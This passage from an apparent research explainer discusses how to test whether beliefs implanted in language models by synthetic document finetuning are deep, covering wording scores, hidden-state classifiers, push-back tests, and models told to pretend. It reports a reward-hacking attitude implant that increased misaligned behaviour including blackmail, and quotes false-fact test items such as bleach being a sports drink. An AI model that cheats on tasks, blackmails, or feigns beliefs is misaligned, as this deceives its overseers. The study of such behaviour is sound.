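With 50 wordings, a well-learned fact almost always fails the strict test, and a barely learned one usually passes the any-wording test. Both scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports the number of wordings. The tester should also use the same number for the original model as for the finetuned one, since extra attempts raise the original model's any-wording score too.

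Random sampling also lowers the strict score. A model with the same 97% chance of passing each wording is not sensitive to wording, but it would pass 20 out of 20 only 54% of the time.

Two tests with different numbers of wordings can still be compared. Suppose one tester used five wordings and another used 40, of which the model passed 36. The second tester can calculate the chance that five wordings drawn from the 40 would all pass:

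(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) = 57%

Averaging this figure over all the facts gives a strict score for five wordings. The calculation assumes that both testers drew their wordings from similar pools, so it can't correct for a difference that arises because one tester wrote harder questions.

### Direct questions and belief depth

Rewording a direct question can't show how deep a belief is. For example, the model finetuned to believe in inverse-cube gravity did well on direct questions but rejected the false law when asked for a critique.

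Most of the SDF models that Slocum and colleagues tested were more robust than that. Telling the models "You were just finetuned on something false" and asking them to answer from first principles lowered the scores only slightly. In another test, a second model argued against the fact for four turns, and the SDF models often argued back with details from their training documents. The facts they abandoned were mainly egregious ones. Models that had the false fact only in a system prompt often abandoned it too.

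The evidence from hidden states depends on how the classifier reading them is trained. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones on general knowledge. It classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a harder test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained classifiers specifically to find the false ones. These identified most of the false facts, but missed every invented event dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

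Classifiers can pick out an implanted fact without detecting disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifiers may have detected a trace of that style. The researchers implanted 20 true facts to control for such effects. When they removed these true facts, the classifiers found some of the false facts more easily, so part of what the classifiers detected probably came from the training method.

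For facts supplied in the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger found a larger gap between simple questions and push-back. Their method reached 86% on simple questions. In the push-back test, a user asks whether the fact is accurate, then says twice that reliable sources contradict it. The finetuned model held on to the fact in 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained by ordinary SDF on a single fact did better under push-back.

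The drop from 86% to 47% overstates how often push-back changed the model's answer. The two tests used different sets of facts, and a conversation counted as a failure if the model rejected the fact in its first reply, before any push-back. Some models also reverse their answers whenever a user insists. Putting the same pressure on true facts would show how much of the drop is due to the implant.

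The finetuned model's hidden states showed little sign of doubt. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's middle-layer hidden states into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after the false fact in the prompt, the original model averaged 0.53 such words per layer. The finetuned model averaged 0.01, the same as for a true fact. So a model can show almost no internal sign of rejecting a fact and still fail to hold on to it in half of its conversations.

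They then trained the model further, rewarding it for acting on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. This raised the push-back result from 47% to 55%. They acknowledge that it also made the scores harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

### A belief that failed to shape later training

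Jose and Stastny found a case where even robustness tests were misleading. They used about 56,000 documents to implant in Llama 3.3 70B the attitude that reward hacking is acceptable behaviour for an AI. The model then expressed this view much more often than before, both in response to direct questions and in related tasks, debates and judgements of its own reward hacking, so the belief looked deep by the standards of the previous section.

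Then they trained the model on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learn to cheat often start to behave badly in unrelated situations too. A training prompt saying that cheating is fine prevents this, so already believing that cheating is fine should have protected the model as well. But the models with the implanted belief behaved worse than models trained without the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, four training runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

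Some of the difference existed before the coding problems, because the documents alone made the model behave badly in one blackmail scenario. Even without that scenario, the coding problems raised the average score by 0.13 for models with the documents and by 0.03 for models without them, so the implanted belief didn't prevent the increase.

Such documents did have an effect in a second experiment, where about 19,000 of them linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. After learning to cheat, the model trained on them gave consequentialist reasons much more often, as the documents implied it should. Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF can add a new association more easily than remove an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. That fits the tendency of models to revert from an implanted false fact to the answer it replaced. However,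 the evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems, and an attitude towards cheating is connected to far more ideas than an oven temperature is.

### A model told to pretend

Agreement across wordings doesn't prove belief either. The honey replication included an attempt to get high scores on the four tests without any finetuning. Stating in the system prompt that honey spoils quickly worked poorly on every test except the multiple-choice one that didn't need to list the true answer. Adding ten examples of answers that went along with obvious falsehoods, such as the Pacific being smaller than Lake Superior, made the unfinetuned model beat the finetuned one on all four tests.

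The examples seemed to work as an instruction to play along, so the author told the model directly to pretend, and it scored 100% on all four tests. Scores stayed at or near 100% when the author added a warning that the model had been finetuned on something false, or a statement of the true fact. A model that pretends this consistently would also have perfect average, strict and any-wording scores.

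Slocum and colleagues tried almost the same instruction on their own facts. The model they told to pretend did well on open questions and on choices between the true and false answers, but its scores fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Both experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The results may differ because the facts were different, or because of which of the two conflicting instructions the model happened to follow. Either way, an instruction to be sceptical won't reliably expose pretence.

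An obvious objection to the pretend experiment is that it misuses the tests. Models generally answer a plain question with what they take to be true, so plain questions remain informative as long as nobody has told the model to pretend. The replication's author accepts this objection when the goal is to measure the beliefs of ordinary models. But researchers who use the scores to develop methods for implanting beliefs may end up selecting a method that works as a hidden instruction to role-play, since models sometimes treat a flat statement of something implausible as a request to play along.

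That concern is strongest for methods that put the fact in the prompt, which is why Sutradhar and Roger fail answers that cite it. After ordinary SDF, the prompt doesn't contain the fact, so the model has nothing there to play along with. The model could still have learned in training to act as if the fact were true, but no test of plain questions would distinguish that from belief.

The author also looked for a question that would make a model drop the pretence if it was only pretending to believe a false fact. The new false fact was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the questions came from users who were about to drink some. The pretending model didn't endorse drinking bleach, but neither did a model finetuned on the false fact, probably because the finetuning had been too light. The author later saw another model produce harmful output in a scenario labelled as fiction, so willingness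 to cause harm isn't a reliable sign of belief.

### What to check before concluding anything about belief

Wordings can also disagree for more mundane reasons than a shallow belief. Ruling these out in this order saves work, because an error at one step makes the later steps meaningless.

1. **Check the grading.** Read the failed replies and look at the rule for a pass. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a larger Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, it acted on the prompted fact about 90% of the time. If citing the prompt counted as a failure, the rate was 20% or less. Rules for ambiguous replies also differ: Jose and Stastny count them against the belief instead of discarding them.

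2. **Check that the wordings are equivalent.** A model told to pretend is useful here. If it is playing a believer in the cake fact and still doesn't answer 450°F to some wording, that wording may be asking something else. This catches bad questions before the finetuned model has answered any of them. A person should still read the wording, since the pretending model can make mistakes too.

3. **Compare with true facts the model already knows.** GPT-4.1 answered only about half as many SimpleQA questions correctly on every wording as on at least one, and nobody had implanted those facts. Uneven recall is therefore normal for facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. The tester should put the same request forms to true facts on a similar subject, preferably ones the model recalls about as well on direct questions. An even better control is a true fact implanted with the same kind of documents,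 because it also shows the effects of the training method.

4. **Compare trained wordings with held-out ones.** A model that passes only the wordings in its documents has probably learned the fact in too narrow a form. The gap has to be larger than the usual difference between two sets of wordings, though. On SimpleQA, taking the most common result across paraphrases turned 11% of GPT-4.1's correct answers wrong and 7% of its wrong answers right, so some change in both directions is to be expected.

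5. **Then consider belief.** If a difference remains, find out which contexts produce it and test those directly, with tasks that need the fact or with challenges to it. True facts should face the same challenges.

Suppose the cake model has passed the first two checks, and the tester compares its answers about the implanted claim with its answers about real cooking temperatures it knew before finetuning. Each score comes from about 100 wordings.

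| Questions | 450°F for cakes | Known temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, in the training documents | 95% | Not applicable |
| Direct, held out | 91% | 96% |
| List entries, held out | 42% | 46% |
| Questions that mention a rival temperature, held out | 35% | 92% |

We can learn little about the implant from the low score on list entries, because the model does almost as badly on temperatures it has always known. The gap between the first two rows is too small to suggest that it memorised particular questions. In the last row, mentioning 350°F usually makes the model drop the implanted answer, whereas mentioning a wrong temperature hardly affects what it says about boiling water or roast chicken. This is the best evidence in the table that the belief is shallow, and averaging that row with the others would hide it.
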